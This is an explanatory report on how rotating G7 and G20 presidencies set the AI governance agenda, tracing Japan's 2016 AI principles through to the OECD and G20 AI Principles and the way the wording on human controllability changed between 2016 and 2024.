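# How rotating summit presidencies set the international AI governance agenda

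## How a G7 or G20 presidency works

The Group of Seven (G7) and the Group of Twenty (G20) are informal clubs of governments whose leaders meet once a year. Neither has a charter or a permanent staff. In each group, one member, called the host, holds the presidency for about a year. It runs the group's meetings and drafts the texts that the leaders agree on.

Hosts have used the presidency to steer artificial intelligence (AI) policy in very different directions, sometimes within the same year. At the French-chaired summit in Évian on 17 June 2026, the G7 leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI. They also asked a group of cyber experts to share information in light of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time (*Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth*, 2026). Less than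 three months later, in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, ministers of the American-chaired G20 agreed on *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), under which governments aim to rely on existing sector rules, limit new rules to gaps and take into account the losses caused by delay.

All seven G7 countries belong to the G20, which also includes China and Russia. That wider membership explains some of the difference between the two texts, but each text also matches its host's goals. France had made reducing global economic imbalances the priority of its presidency, and the request about frontier models appears in a statement on that subject. The United States had promised to refocus the G20 on growth.

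### Members and turns

The G7 consists of the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan. It began with six of them at Rambouillet in 1975, after the first oil crisis, and Canada joined a year later. Russia took part from the late 1990s until 2014, when the other members excluded it for annexing Crimea. The European Union attends every summit but never holds the presidency, because it is a bloc of 27 countries and not a single nation (Malay Mail, 2026). The French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2026) lists the hosts as Italy in 2024, Canada in 2025, France in 2026 and the United States in 2027.

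The G20 started in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors, and its leaders began meeting in 2008, during the global financial crisis. Its members are 19 countries, the European Union and, since 2023, the African Union, which together produce at least 80% of the world's output. The South African presidency's G20 website describes five groups of up to four countries, mostly regional, with the chair passing each year to a country from a different group. All countries in the group whose turn it is have an equal claim. The leaders wrote this system down at their Cannes summit in 2011 and first applied it to China's presidency in 2016. South Africa closed the first full cycle in 2025 and the United States opened the second, so the United States will chair the G20 and the G7 in consecutive years.

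### The host's year

A G7 presidency runs from January to December, but the summit usually falls around the middle of the year. In 2026 the French economy minister presented the priorities for finance and digital policy on 3 February, and trade ministers met on 23 February, according to the G7 Research Group's *The Road to France's 2026 G7 Evian Summit*. The leaders arrived in Évian on 15 June. France therefore had five and a half months between taking the chair and hosting the summit, a schedule that favours a host that has already chosen its subjects. The G20 host has longer to prepare. The United States took over in December 2025 and set its summit, at Doral in Florida, for December 2026.

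Leaders do little of the drafting. Each appoints a sherpa, a personal representative who negotiates the summit text beforehand. The Global Summitry Project's *G7 Overview* describes G7 sherpas as doing most of the bargaining, with help from deputies for foreign affairs and finance. The resulting communiqué, or leaders' declaration, binds governments politically but not legally. In the G20, sherpas run one of two tracks, and finance ministers and central bank governors run the other.

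Below the sherpas, ministers hold meetings on single subjects, called ministerials, and often issue their own texts. The Carolina Principles came from one of these meetings, and the American host planned to ask the leaders to formally adopt them at Doral, The Star reported in *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). Officials prepare the ministerials in working groups, and the host's ministries do much of the organising. In 2026, France divided its G7 presidency into seven ministerial tracks with almost 60 working groups, and the French Treasury and the Banque de France ran the finance track.

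A host can start a working group that continues after its year ends. China convened the first G20 task force on the digital economy in 2016, and Italy turned it into a working group in 2021. Hosts have been more willing to add groups than to close them. By 2025 the G20 had 21 working groups. One member government blamed this on "inflationary inertia", according to the *G20@20 Review* (2025), which South Africa's G20 Presidency based largely on a survey that 20 of the 21 members answered. But the United States built its 2026 programme around four working groups.

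The host also chooses the guests. A G7 presidency can invite any outside countries it likes. G20 members agreed in Seoul in 2010 to cap guests at five, at least two of them African, but have not always kept to that limit, and South Africa had nine in 2025. Guests can also come from outside government. At Évian, France gave AI company executives a formal session with the leaders, which Kirton (2026) notes in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* was only the second such session with business in the G7's history. The first was with internet executives at Deauville, also in France, in 2011.

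### Consensus without a secretariat

Every member must accept a G7 or G20 text before it is adopted. If members can't agree, the chair can publish a statement in its own name and record who objected. This happened in September 2026, when G20 finance ministers met in Asheville, North Carolina, and China objected to several paragraphs, including those on global risks and imbalances. At the trade ministerial in Milwaukee, the United States could not get agreement on forced labour in supply chains or on a proposal it backed about excess industrial capacity. In November, the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reviewed these cases in *The G20 under Trump* and concluded that a shorter agenda does not by itself produce more consensus.

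The lack of a secretariat matters most after a summit, because no office is responsible for checking what happened to the previous year's promises. About 70% of G20 members told the South African reviewers that they lacked an easily accessible archive of past documents, and many rely on a database at the University of Toronto. Yet 80% said the present level of informality was appropriate, since it lets leaders react quickly and accept wording they would refuse in a treaty.

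The G20 uses a troika, in which the previous, current and next hosts work together to hand over unfinished business. The leaders formalised it at Cannes in 2011. Fewer than half of the members think it has been effective in following up on past commitments. Some members want to strengthen it, but many caution that a larger role, including joint priorities over several years, may conflict with each host's right to set its own agenda. The troika broke down in 2026 because the United States did not invite South Africa, the previous host, to its meetings. The G7 has no equivalent, but Victor Cha, John Hamre and John Ikenberry proposed in 2025 to give it a troika and a permanent secretariat (G7 Research Group, 2026).

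International organisations fill part of the gap, since their staff and budgets carry over from one presidency to the next. The Food and Agriculture Organization hosts the G20's information system on agricultural markets, and the World Bank hosts its Pandemic Fund. For the G7 the natural partner is the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body to which all seven countries belong. At Évian the leaders called on the OECD and the International Monetary Fund to monitor and report on how the domestic policies of major economies add to global imbalances, a task for which the G7 has no analysts of its own. The OECD benefits too, because a request from seven heads of government gives its work a political weight that a committee report rarely has. A G7 project in the OECD's work programme can also continue under a host with no interest in it.

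### What a chair can do, and what stops it

EU member states take turns to preside over the Council, where their ministers negotiate legislation. In *The Agenda-Shaping Powers of the EU Council Presidency* (2003), the political scientist Jonas Tallberg argued that the chair can influence the agenda in three ways. It can introduce a new subject (agenda-setting), give more or less weight to subjects already there (agenda-structuring), or keep a subject off (agenda exclusion). He drew mainly on the six presidencies from Germany in 1999 to Belgium in 2001. EU scholars had long doubted that a rotating chair has any real power, and Tallberg argued that the sceptics had looked for influence too narrowly.

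Exclusion is the hardest form of agenda control to see, because a subject that never comes up leaves no text. It shows most clearly when a new host drops subjects that earlier hosts had taken up. Climate, health and development finance had all become regular G20 business by 2025, but none was a theme of the four working groups under the American presidency.

Tallberg argues in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations* (2006) that governments, though protective of their sovereignty, give one of their number such powers because bargaining among many parties tends to fail without a chair. Agendas become too crowded to work through. Negotiators also hide what they would accept, for fear that others will exploit it, so talks can collapse even when a deal exists that would leave everyone better off. Governments therefore let the chair order the agenda, and they tell it their true limits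 in private meetings so that it can write a single draft for all to work from. They also let it speak for the group to outsiders.

The chair can also use these tools to serve its own interests. Suppose members would accept any of three wordings over no text at all, but each wording benefits some members more than others. Because the chair knows everyone's limits and drafts the text, it can steer the group to the wording it likes best. In Tallberg's account, the chair first helps the group reach a worthwhile agreement and then shifts the division of the gains in its own favor.

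He also describes limits on the chair's power. The tightest is consensus, because a chair that needs every member's assent can get only what the most reluctant member will accept. *The Power of the Chair in International Bargaining* (2002), an earlier version of the theory, predicts lowest-common-denominator results. A chair whose views lie near the middle of the group has an easier time than one at the edge. Members also expect a chair to be impartial, and one that openly abuses the office may lose goodwill later. The American presidency in 2026 casts doubt on how much that expectation restrains chairs, since by the Lowy Institute's account the host presented national benefit as the presidency's core purpose.

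Because every government in a rotating presidency eventually holds the chair, each tends to go along with the others' favourite subjects, and no host can exploit the office for longer than its term. Tallberg names discontinuity as the main weakness of the model. The G20's record fits this account well. Mutual tolerance is a plausible reason the number of working groups grew to 21, and members name weak continuity among the main causes of the group's decline.

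Frank Häge, a political scientist at the University of Limerick, later tested the idea with better data in *The scheduling power of the EU Council Presidency*. He used records of how long the Council's working parties met each month, by policy area, from 1995 to 2014. A considerable part of the change in each policy area's share of attention coincided with changes of presidency. Häge also stresses that each chair inherits an agenda and has to coordinate with others. His data measure only attention, and a host may draw attention to a subject without changing anyone's policy.

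Findings about the EU may not carry over to the G7 and G20, and Tallberg (2009) himself raises a similar concern, that the EU may be one of a kind. An EU chair works on legislative proposals that the European Commission has drafted, and ministers can pass many of them by majority vote. A G7 or G20 host starts with fewer proposals already under discussion and needs every member's consent at the end. It should therefore have more freedom than an EU chair to choose subjects, but less power to settle what the group says about them. It also lacks the EU's permanent officials, so whatever it begins depends on the next host's goodwill unless someone else takes it over.

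### Four tests of persistence

A host's initiative can last in several senses, and it may pass one of these tests while failing the rest.

1. Later texts repeat it. This is the cheapest form of survival, since copying a paragraph from last year's communiqué costs a sherpa nothing.
2. An organisation runs it, with staff whose work continues when the chair moves on.
3. Someone pays for it beyond the host's own year.
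4. Governments or companies change their conduct because of it. This matters most and is the hardest to establish, because they may have been going to act that way regardless.

The Okinawa Charter on the Global Information Society, which G8 leaders adopted at a Japanese-hosted summit in 2000, shows how much the results of the tests can differ. When G7 ministers for information and communications technology met at Takamatsu in April 2016, their declaration still referred to the Charter (Dragus 2016, *G7 ICT Ministers Make Advances in Kagawa*). By the first test, it had lasted sixteen years. But Japan was the host again in 2016, so the government still using the Charter was the one that had sponsored it. The Takamatsu meeting was the ministers' first in twenty years, so the G7 had not convened them since before the Charter was adopted. Dragus also cites a compliance rate of 84.5% for the leaders'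 priority commitments on information technology between 1996 and 2014. That figure covers many commitments besides the Charter, and it measures whether governments did what they had said they would, which they might have done without any summit.

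## Japan 2016: eight principles for AI developers at Takamatsu

Japan chaired the G7 in 2016 and revived its meeting of information and communications technology (ICT) ministers, which had not been held for 21 years. The ministers met in Takamatsu on 29 and 30 April. There Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese communications minister, proposed that the G7 start work on international principles for AI developers.

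Her proposal came up in the first of four sessions, alongside the Internet of Things (everyday objects connected to networks). The rest of the agenda covered internet access, the free flow of data, cybersecurity and development. Canada sent an assistant deputy minister and France a director general instead of a minister.

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications had prepared the proposal quickly. By its account, a panel of 37 experts under Osamu Sudo of the University of Tokyo first met on 2 February 2016 and published its interim report on 15 April, two weeks before the meeting. The panel estimated that AI would be worth 121 trillion yen (about 1.1 trillion dollars) to Japan around 2045, which gave the government an economic reason to encourage the technology. The government also had to address public worries. AlphaGo, a program built by Google, had just beaten one of the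 world's best Go players, and The Nation's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016) cited experts who expected AI to surpass the human brain by 2045.

### The eight principles

Takaichi's paper, the ministry's *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, fits on one page. It concerns "AI to be networked", meaning AI systems that operate over the internet or other networks, which helps to explain why a communications ministry took the lead. The eight principles are:

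1. Transparency: people should be able to explain and verify what the system does.
2. User assistance: the system should help its users and give them suitable opportunities to choose for themselves.
3. Controllability: humans should be able to control the system.
4. Security: the system should be robust and dependable. The Nation's report added that it should resist cyberattacks, so that nobody with bad intentions can take it over.
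5. Safety: the system should not endanger the life or body of its users or of anyone else.
6. Privacy: the system should not infringe the privacy of users or third parties.
7. Ethics: researchers should respect human dignity and individual autonomy in their work.
8. Accountability: researchers and developers should answer to users and to others whom the system affects.

Under the principles, developers are to "ensure" transparency, controllability and security, but only to "give consideration" to user assistance, safety and privacy. The weaker wording seems odd for safety. Perhaps the panel thought that a developer can build in a means of control but cannot guarantee that a system will never hurt anyone.

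Controllability is the principle closest to today's concern about losing control of AI, but it takes up only one line of the paper. According to The Nation's fuller report, officials wanted people to be able to stop an out-of-control AI program in an emergency and correct its "wrong trains of thought". A person may be able to switch a system off without knowing how to repair the fault, in which case it will go wrong again when it restarts. In a network, stopping one program does not necessarily stop others that have already acted on its output. Japan's paper left open whether the developer, the operator or the user should hold the control, and how anyone would test for controllability.

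### What Japan asked for

In the paper, Japan called for discussions toward an international guideline for AI research and development, but Takaichi did not ask the other ministers to adopt these principles. The guideline would use OECD guidelines on subjects such as privacy and security as its reference. Those are recommendations that governments can draw on when they write their own rules. Yukiko Tsuchiya, an official at the ministry, later described the intended result as a "non-regulatory and non-binding international framework" (Tsuchiya (2018), in *Towards AI Network Society*).

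The Nation had reported in mid-April that the government wanted something stricter: international rules with which developers would "have to comply". Either the newspaper overstated the plan or the ministry softened it before the meeting. A non-binding guideline was the natural choice for Japan. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* explains that the country regulates AI at home through broad soft-law frameworks and amends laws for particular sectors when it sees a need. A non-binding guideline also committed the other governments to less, and all of them had to consent.

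### What the ministers adopted

By Japan's account, the proposal succeeded. Tsuchiya wrote in 2018 that the participating countries had agreed to it. Six months after the meeting, the economist Kazuyuki Shiba wrote in *Issues of Security and Ethical Responsibility that Accompany the Development of AI* (2016) that the ministers had endorsed it.

Takaichi and her ministry described the outcome more cautiously at the time. After the first day, she told reporters that she had been "generally supported" in calling for further discussion (The Japan Times, 2016). The ministry's press release of 30 April, *Outcomes of the G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa* (2016), uses "we agreed" for cooperation on the Internet of Things, for opposing rules that force companies to keep data inside a country, and for research on cyberattacks, but "Japan proposed" for AI.

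The closing press conference supports the same conclusion. In the ministry's transcript, *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa, Joint Press Conference* (2016), Takaichi says that the G7 should lead in developing AI principles and work with the OECD and the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The heads of the other seven delegations, including the European Union's, then gave their impressions of the meeting, and none of them mentioned AI. Takaichi returned to the subject when answering the first question from the press, and a second reporter then asked Ed Vaizey, the British minister, for his view of the eight principles. He called Japan's approach "very sensible" and said that Britain would like to help refine them. This was support from only one government, and it was for further work on the principles.

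The adopted texts contain even less on AI. The G7's *Charter for the Digitally Connected World* (2016), which set out the ministers' long-term goals, does not contain the word "AI". In the Joint Declaration, the ministers named AI once, in a list of emerging technologies with the Internet of Things, big data, 5G and robotics. They reaffirmed their commitment to encourage research on these technologies and planned to take the broader social and economic implications into account "while remaining technology neutral". Technology neutrality usually means that policy should not single out one technology, which is in tension with a guideline for AI alone.

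Japan's proposal did get into the annex to the declaration, where members listed projects that they would welcome partners on. In one entry, Japan, Germany and Italy offered to study networked AI and to "discuss and share information on possible principles" for developing it (G7), but the United States, Britain, France and Canada did not join that entry. In its list of results from the meeting, the ministry labelled the paper with the eight principles "Distributed material" to distinguish it from the three texts that the ministers had adopted.

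The G7 therefore adopted none of the eight principles, and three of its members undertook to discuss possible ones. Tsuchiya's statement that countries "agreed" is defensible, because Takaichi had asked only for discussion and no delegation objected in public, but it could easily lead readers to think the G7 had approved the principles. Kathy Brown, then president of the Internet Society, spent a week in Japan around the meeting. In CircleID's *Reflections on the G7 ICT Ministers Meeting in Japan* (2016), she praised its results on internet openness, privacy and cybersecurity but did not mention AI.

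### The draft guidelines of 2017

Follow-up depended on the next host, because the ministers had committed to review progress at future meetings only "at the Presidency's discretion". But they welcomed Italy's intention to convene them again in 2017. Italy was a promising successor for Japan's purposes, since it had signed up to the AI entry in the annex.

Japan tried to influence Italy's agenda before its own year was over. It held a review meeting in December 2016 and then set out its recommendations in the ministry's *Follow up Report of the Charter and the Joint Declaration*. One of the five priorities it proposed for 2017 was to continue studying the effects of AI networking and to discuss development principles with organisations such as the OECD. But the emphasis had begun to change, and the ministry now suggested that it might be necessary to focus on the benefits of AI networking.

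Meanwhile the ministry had set up an advisory body, the Conference toward AI Network Society, with members from industry and academia and observers from government agencies and research institutes. According to a ministry timetable, it first met on 31 October 2016. The timetable also included a public consultation, an OECD technology forum in November, a forum to be held jointly with the OECD, and the Italian ministerial. In March 2017 Japan held an international forum with G7 members and international organisations. The Conference finished its *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions* in July, two months before the Italian ministerial.

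The draft had nine principles. The new one, collaboration, asks developers to think about whether their systems can connect and work with others. The original eight remained, but the ministry's English summary of the draft, in Tsuchiya's slides, asks less of developers than the 2016 paper did:

| Principle | Paper of April 2016 | Draft of July 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Ensure the ability to explain and verify the system's behaviour | Pay attention to whether inputs and outputs are verifiable and judgments explainable |
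| Controllability | Ensure that humans can control the system | Pay attention to controllability |
| Security | Ensure that the system is robust and dependable | Pay attention to security |
| Safety | Give consideration so that the system does not endanger lives or bodies | Take into consideration that the system will not harm life, body or property |

The softer verbs may partly reflect translation, but they also fit the "basic philosophies" that the Conference placed before the principles. These included balancing benefits and risks, technological neutrality, and avoiding an "excessive burden on developers". They also described the guidelines as non-binding soft law that stakeholders would share internationally, along with their best practices. *Japan's Response to New Technologies* (2018), a journal article on the draft, describes a process of conflict and accommodation behind it.

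The change is large for controllability. A duty to ensure human control would rule out releasing a system that nobody can stop, but a developer who only has to pay attention to controllability could conclude that the problem is hard and release the system anyway.

### Turin and "human-centric AI"

The Italian presidency held a joint ministerial on ICT and industry in Turin in September 2017. This time, AI had its own heading in the declaration. The ministers endorsed "human-centric A.I." as a source of innovation and growth (G7) and developed the idea in an annex.

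The phrase means, roughly, that people's welfare and values should guide the technology. Its origin is unclear. Japan's draft guidelines, published two months earlier, begin with the aim of a "human-centered society", and the ministers mentioned Japan's guidelines in the annex. But the G7 leaders had already adopted a "People-Centred Action Plan" on innovation, skills and labour in Taormina, Italy, in May. The Italian host may have taken the wording from its own summit, from Japan's guidelines, or from both.

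The ministers acknowledged Takaichi's proposal most clearly in the annex, where they described events held since 2016 as building on the debate begun at Takamatsu and named the ministry's guidelines as an example. They did not adopt the guidelines, but they recognised a need for "further information sharing and discussion" and looked forward to more dialogue, supported by the OECD (G7).

The annex also gives some idea of which of Japan's concerns the ministers took up. They noted discussions about economic growth, job creation, productivity, innovation, accountability, transparency, privacy, cybersecurity and safety. The list includes five of Japan's principles, if cybersecurity counts as security, but not controllability. The ministers mentioned ethical issues separately. Growth comes first in the list, as it did in most of the declaration.

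### Why the proposal kept moving

The proposal lasted partly because the ministry that wrote it kept working on it. The G7 had no secretariat to do so, and Italy had no obligation to take it up. The ministry had its own officials and expert panel, and it brought a more developed text to each new meeting. The annex entry with Germany and Italy contained little, but it gave Japan an agreed reason to raise the subject again.

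The proposal could also be developed at the OECD. Japan's original paper had named OECD guidelines as its model, and Andrew Wyckoff, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, had attended Takamatsu as an observer. Work at the OECD could continue whoever chaired the G7, and the organisation had a procedure for turning such discussions into a recommendation. In October 2017, a month after Turin, the OECD and the Japanese ministry held a two-day conference in Paris called "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policy".

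Ken Sakamura of Toyo University traces the OECD and G20 AI Principles of 2019 directly to the 2016 proposal (Sakamura, in *Recommendations for the G7 Hiroshima Summit*). The order of events and the ministry's work with the OECD in between support him. It is harder to say whether the OECD would have taken up the subject without Japan. It might well have, though perhaps later and with a different first draft, since interest in AI was not limited to Japan. The US National Science and Technology Council had also produced a report on the future of AI, and Google, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016 to promote beneficial uses of the technology.

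We lack evidence that the guidelines changed what developers did. The OECD's database of national AI policies lists them as *AI R&D Guidelines*, with "No" in the field for evaluation.

Takaichi returned to the subject as prime minister, an office she took in October 2025. In March 2026 she sent a message to a Tokyo meeting of countries that support the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 work on advanced AI that Japan had started in 2023. She presented that work as a continuation of what she had begun in 2016 (Takaichi (2026), in *The Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*). This is a politician's account of her own record, but Japan's involvement over the decade is not in doubt.

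She also attended the Évian summit that June. At a working lunch with leaders and AI company executives, she called AI an engine of growth and said it was important to address the serious risks of frontier AI (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"*, 2026). On 9 November, she told an online meeting hosted by the French government that loss of control and the use of AI in cyberattacks were new security challenges that no country could handle alone. She added that Japan wanted to host an AI summit soon (*Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*, 2026).

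## Japan 2019: the OECD principles reach the G20

Japan chaired the G20 for the first time in 2019. It no longer had to promote its own draft, because the OECD had just finished a set of AI principles that all its members accepted. OECD ministers adopted the principles in Paris on 22 May. G20 ministers took them up at Tsukuba on 9 June, followed by G20 leaders at Osaka on 29 June. This brought in China, Russia and four other governments that had not signed the OECD text.

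### Drafting at the OECD

According to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisation's committee on digital policy agreed to form an expert group in May 2018. The group had more than 50 members from government, business, universities, trade unions and civil society, and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the group's work into a draft and approved it in mid-March.

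Japan was well represented in the group. The OECD list of members includes Osamu Sudoh, the professor who had led the communications ministry's panel in 2016, and an official from the ministry also contributed. Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister, was the chair. IBM, Microsoft, DeepMind and OpenAI had people in the group, and Russia sent two experts although it was not an OECD member. The list has nobody from China, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia or South Africa, whose governments came to the subject in the G20 after others had settled the wording.

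The Recommendation has two sections. The first is for everyone with a stake in AI, and above all for "AI actors", the organisations and people who play an active part in a system's life, from design to operation. Its five principles in 2019 were:

1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: stakeholders should use AI to benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequality.
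2. Human-centred values and fairness: AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and build in safeguards to that end.
3. Transparency and explainability: people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those it harms should be able to challenge the result.
4. Robustness, security and safety: systems should work properly in normal use, foreseeable misuse and adverse conditions, without unreasonable safety risk. AI actors should keep records that allow later analysis and manage risks throughout the system's life.
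5. Accountability: AI actors should answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other principles.

The second section contains five recommendations to governments:

1. Invest in AI research and development, including open datasets.
2. Foster a digital ecosystem for AI, such as infrastructure and safe ways to share data.
3. Shape a policy environment that helps AI move from research into use, for example by letting developers test systems under controlled conditions.
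4. Train people and prepare for changes in the labour market, with support for workers who lose their jobs.
5. Cooperate internationally on knowledge, technical standards and comparable measurements.

Six of the eight principles Japan proposed in 2016 (transparency, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability) have clear counterparts in the first section of the OECD text. The other two, user assistance and controllability, do not. The OECD added inclusive growth and advice to governments, neither of which was needed in Japan's paper because it was written for developers.

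The Recommendation is not legally binding, but the OECD expects governments that adhere to it to do their best to carry it out. Non-members may adhere too. Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania signed up at the start alongside the 36 members, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

### What the G20 accepted at Tsukuba and Osaka

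As an OECD member, Japan could see the draft OECD principles in March, almost three months before it hosted the G20 ministerial meeting. G20 trade and digital economy ministers met jointly for the first time at Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June. Masatoshi Ishida, who now held Takaichi's former post as minister for internal affairs and communications, co-chaired the digital session. His ministry later presented the outcome as the G20's first agreement on AI principles (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Result of the G20 Ibaraki-Tsukuba Ministerial Meeting on Trade and Digital Economy*).

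The G20 ministers annexed both sections of the OECD text to their statement, almost word for word, under the title "G20 AI Principles". The G20 "supports" the first section, which sets out principles for AI actors, but only "takes note of" the second, which makes recommendations to the governments themselves. In diplomatic usage, governments take note of a text to acknowledge it without approving it.

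The public record does not show who wanted the weaker verb, because the statement does not attribute it to any member and the G20 does not publish its negotiations. One plausible motive is that the second section would have had governments advise themselves on public spending, regulation and labour policy. It also asks them to work together "in the OECD", to which eight of the G20's 19 countries did not belong. Human rights do not explain the split, because they appear in the section that every member supported.

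China's and Saudi Arabia's support in June for the sentence on human rights and "democratic values" was the more surprising part of the outcome. In May, the news article *America and its economic allies have announced five "democratic" principles for AI* had contrasted the OECD principles with China's use of AI for face recognition and surveillance. Supporting the sentence did not require either government to change anything at home.

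The G20 also left out the Recommendation's definitions, so the annex refers to "AI actors" without defining the term. It omitted the OECD Council's instruction to monitor implementation and report within five years, and created no review of its own.

Three weeks later at Osaka, the G20 leaders promised to put people at the centre of their approach to AI. They also welcomed the ministers' principles, which they described as "non-binding". The same paragraph covered regulatory sandboxes, digital security and smart cities, and the leaders did not mention the difference between the two sections. The ITUC, the international trade union confederation, observed that the leaders had not gone into specifics, but it still thought the outcome worth tracking.

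By December 2023, eight countries outside the OECD had adhered to its Recommendation: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine (OECD (2024)). China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa had not, even though the G20 had endorsed the principles at Osaka.

### Controllability from 2016 to 2024

The principle of controllability shows how the content changed as the texts moved between forums.

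| Text | Words on human control | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's paper, April 2016 | "Ensuring controllability of the AI network system by humans" | Developers |
| Japan's draft, July 2017 | "Pay attention to the controllability of AI systems" | Developers |
| OECD and G20 texts, 2019 | "capacity for human determination", as one example of a safeguard | AI actors |
| OECD revision, May 2024 | Systems "can be overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed" | Not specified |

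The wording had already softened between the paper by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the draft that Tsuchiya summarised. The OECD then dropped controllability as a principle. Sudoh was in the expert group, so its members very probably knew of the idea, but the OECD's background note does not explain the omission.

The nearest phrase in the 2019 text, "capacity for human determination", belongs to the principle on human rights and fairness, where it helps to protect people from unjust treatment by a machine. A bank that lets an employee overrule an automated loan refusal has provided for human determination, but it may still be unable to shut down a system that starts to behave in ways its staff don't understand. Japan's officials had worried about that inability in 2016.

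Under the fourth principle, on safety, AI systems should pose no "unreasonable safety risk". A developer who had built no way to stop a system could still argue that it met this standard.

The OECD restored part of the controllability idea when it revised its principles in May 2024, eight years after Takamatsu. In its preparatory review, the OECD linked the new clause to discussions about humans losing control of AI, a main topic at the AI Safety Summit that Britain had hosted in November 2023. The idea therefore returned through a British initiative outside the G7 and G20.

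The new clause goes further than the 2017 draft because it requires that a system can be overridden or repaired when it "risks causing undue harm" or shows "undesired behaviour". The return of repair recalls 2016, when Japanese officials wanted to be able to correct a faulty program as well as stop it. The OECD also replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight" and extended that safeguard to risks from misuse.

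The clause is still weaker than the original. It calls for mechanisms only "as appropriate", and does not state who must provide them or how anyone would test them. Unlike the 2016 paper, it does not specify that humans must be the ones in control, though the OECD's background note refers to "human interaction". It also depends on someone noticing the bad behaviour in time.

The revision did not change the G20's 2019 annex, so a government that cites the G20 AI Principles is citing a text without the override clause.

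### Data free flow with trust

Japan's other phrase at Osaka was "data free flow with trust", which Prime Minister Shinzo Abe had introduced at Davos in January 2019. The G20 leaders argued that data crossing borders raises productivity and innovation but also causes problems of privacy, data protection, intellectual property and security. If governments dealt with those problems, they argued, people and businesses would trust the system and data could flow more freely.

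The phrase joins two aims that can conflict, since the simplest way to protect data is often to restrict where it goes. The leaders did not decide which aim should take priority. They agreed that countries should respect "legal frameworks, both domestic and international" and make their different frameworks interoperable. A government with strict rules on exporting data could accept this as easily as one that opposed such rules.

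Some members went further and launched the "Osaka Track" at the summit to support rule-making on electronic commerce at the World Trade Organization. The Disruptive Competition Project's *Japan, G20 Shine Spotlight on Digital Trade* reported that 24 delegations joined the statement and aimed for substantial progress by June 2020. Japan got all members to accept the phrase, but India and South Africa stayed out of the Osaka Track.

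Critics thought the leaders had favoured the free flow of data too strongly. Japan Press Weekly, a left-wing publication, complained that the declaration had no concrete measures on privacy and security. It also reported that the C20, the G20's civil society group, had given the leaders one mark out of five on the digital economy because they had put growth ahead of human rights.

Japan's phrase "data free flow with trust" matters for AI because companies train and run AI systems on data from many countries. At Osaka, Japan put data flows and AI in neighbouring paragraphs of the leaders' declaration, but the G20 did not connect them. Neither paragraph deals with data that a developer collects in one country to train a system for use in another.

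### The next three hosts

Saudi Arabia, which held the G20 presidency in 2020, had not adhered to the OECD Recommendation and was not obliged to continue Japan's work. Yet at its digital ministerial, ministers removed the distinction made at Tsukuba between the two sections of the principles. In the text that Eye of Riyadh published, they "support the G20 AI Principles" and explicitly include both sections. Each member also undertook to advance the principles "in accordance with national priorities", which left every government free to decide how much to do.

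The ministers also took note of an annex with examples of national policies that advance the principles, which they called a first step. Members could fill such a list with existing policies. Still, governments that had only acknowledged the second section in 2019 supported it a year later.

Under Italy's presidency in 2021, G20 digital ministers reaffirmed the principles at Trieste but applied them more narrowly, collecting examples of policies to help small firms and start-ups adopt AI. This moved the emphasis further from what developers should do towards how businesses could benefit.

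Indonesia gave AI less attention in 2022. Its three digital priorities were connectivity after the pandemic, digital skills, and cross-border data flows, for which it used Japan's phrase "data free flow with trust". Russia's invasion of Ukraine had divided the members, and the digital ministers' meeting in Bali produced a chair's summary instead of an agreed declaration. That year Japan's phrase shaped the G20's digital agenda more than the AI principles did.

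### What governments did with the principles

The OECD kept working on the principles while the G20 changed hosts. In February 2020 it launched an online observatory of AI policy and a network of experts, which later grew to more than 400 people. In 2022 it set up a permanent working party on AI governance.

In its five-year review, the OECD concluded that governments were implementing the Recommendation. Only a few countries had a national AI strategy in 2017, but by January 2024, 41 of the 46 adhering governments had one. The observatory's database held 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. South Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye had drawn on the principles in their national strategies, and Britain and Israel in their own principles for regulators.

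These numbers show that governments were active, but not that the principles caused the activity. National contact points report their own countries' initiatives, and the database counts strategies whether or not they have been carried out. Some of the review's examples predate the Recommendation. The review lists Japan's 2017 AI R&D Guidelines, a precursor of the OECD text, among guidelines largely aligned with that text. It also cites a 2016 French law on algorithms in government as an example of how adherents promote transparency.

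The clearest influence is on legal definitions. The G20 had left the OECD's definition of an "AI system" out of its annex, but the definition later entered binding law. The OECD revised it in November 2023 to cover generative AI, and the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both adopted the revised version.

Governments also told the OECD that their main difficulty with the principles was turning such general statements into practical measures. Some wanted the OECD to assess whether the principles suit frontier models, and several said that countries would need regulation as well. The OECD's questionnaire on advanced AI is weak evidence for ranking governments' worries, because only seven respondents named the main risks, while 17 named the main opportunities.

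In February 2026, the OECD published an index to track how countries carry out the Recommendation (OECD (2026)). According to a library record, the index focuses on the five recommendations to governments. That makes sense for an organisation of governments, but it leaves open whether developers follow the principles addressed to them.

### Was wide agreement worth the vagueness?

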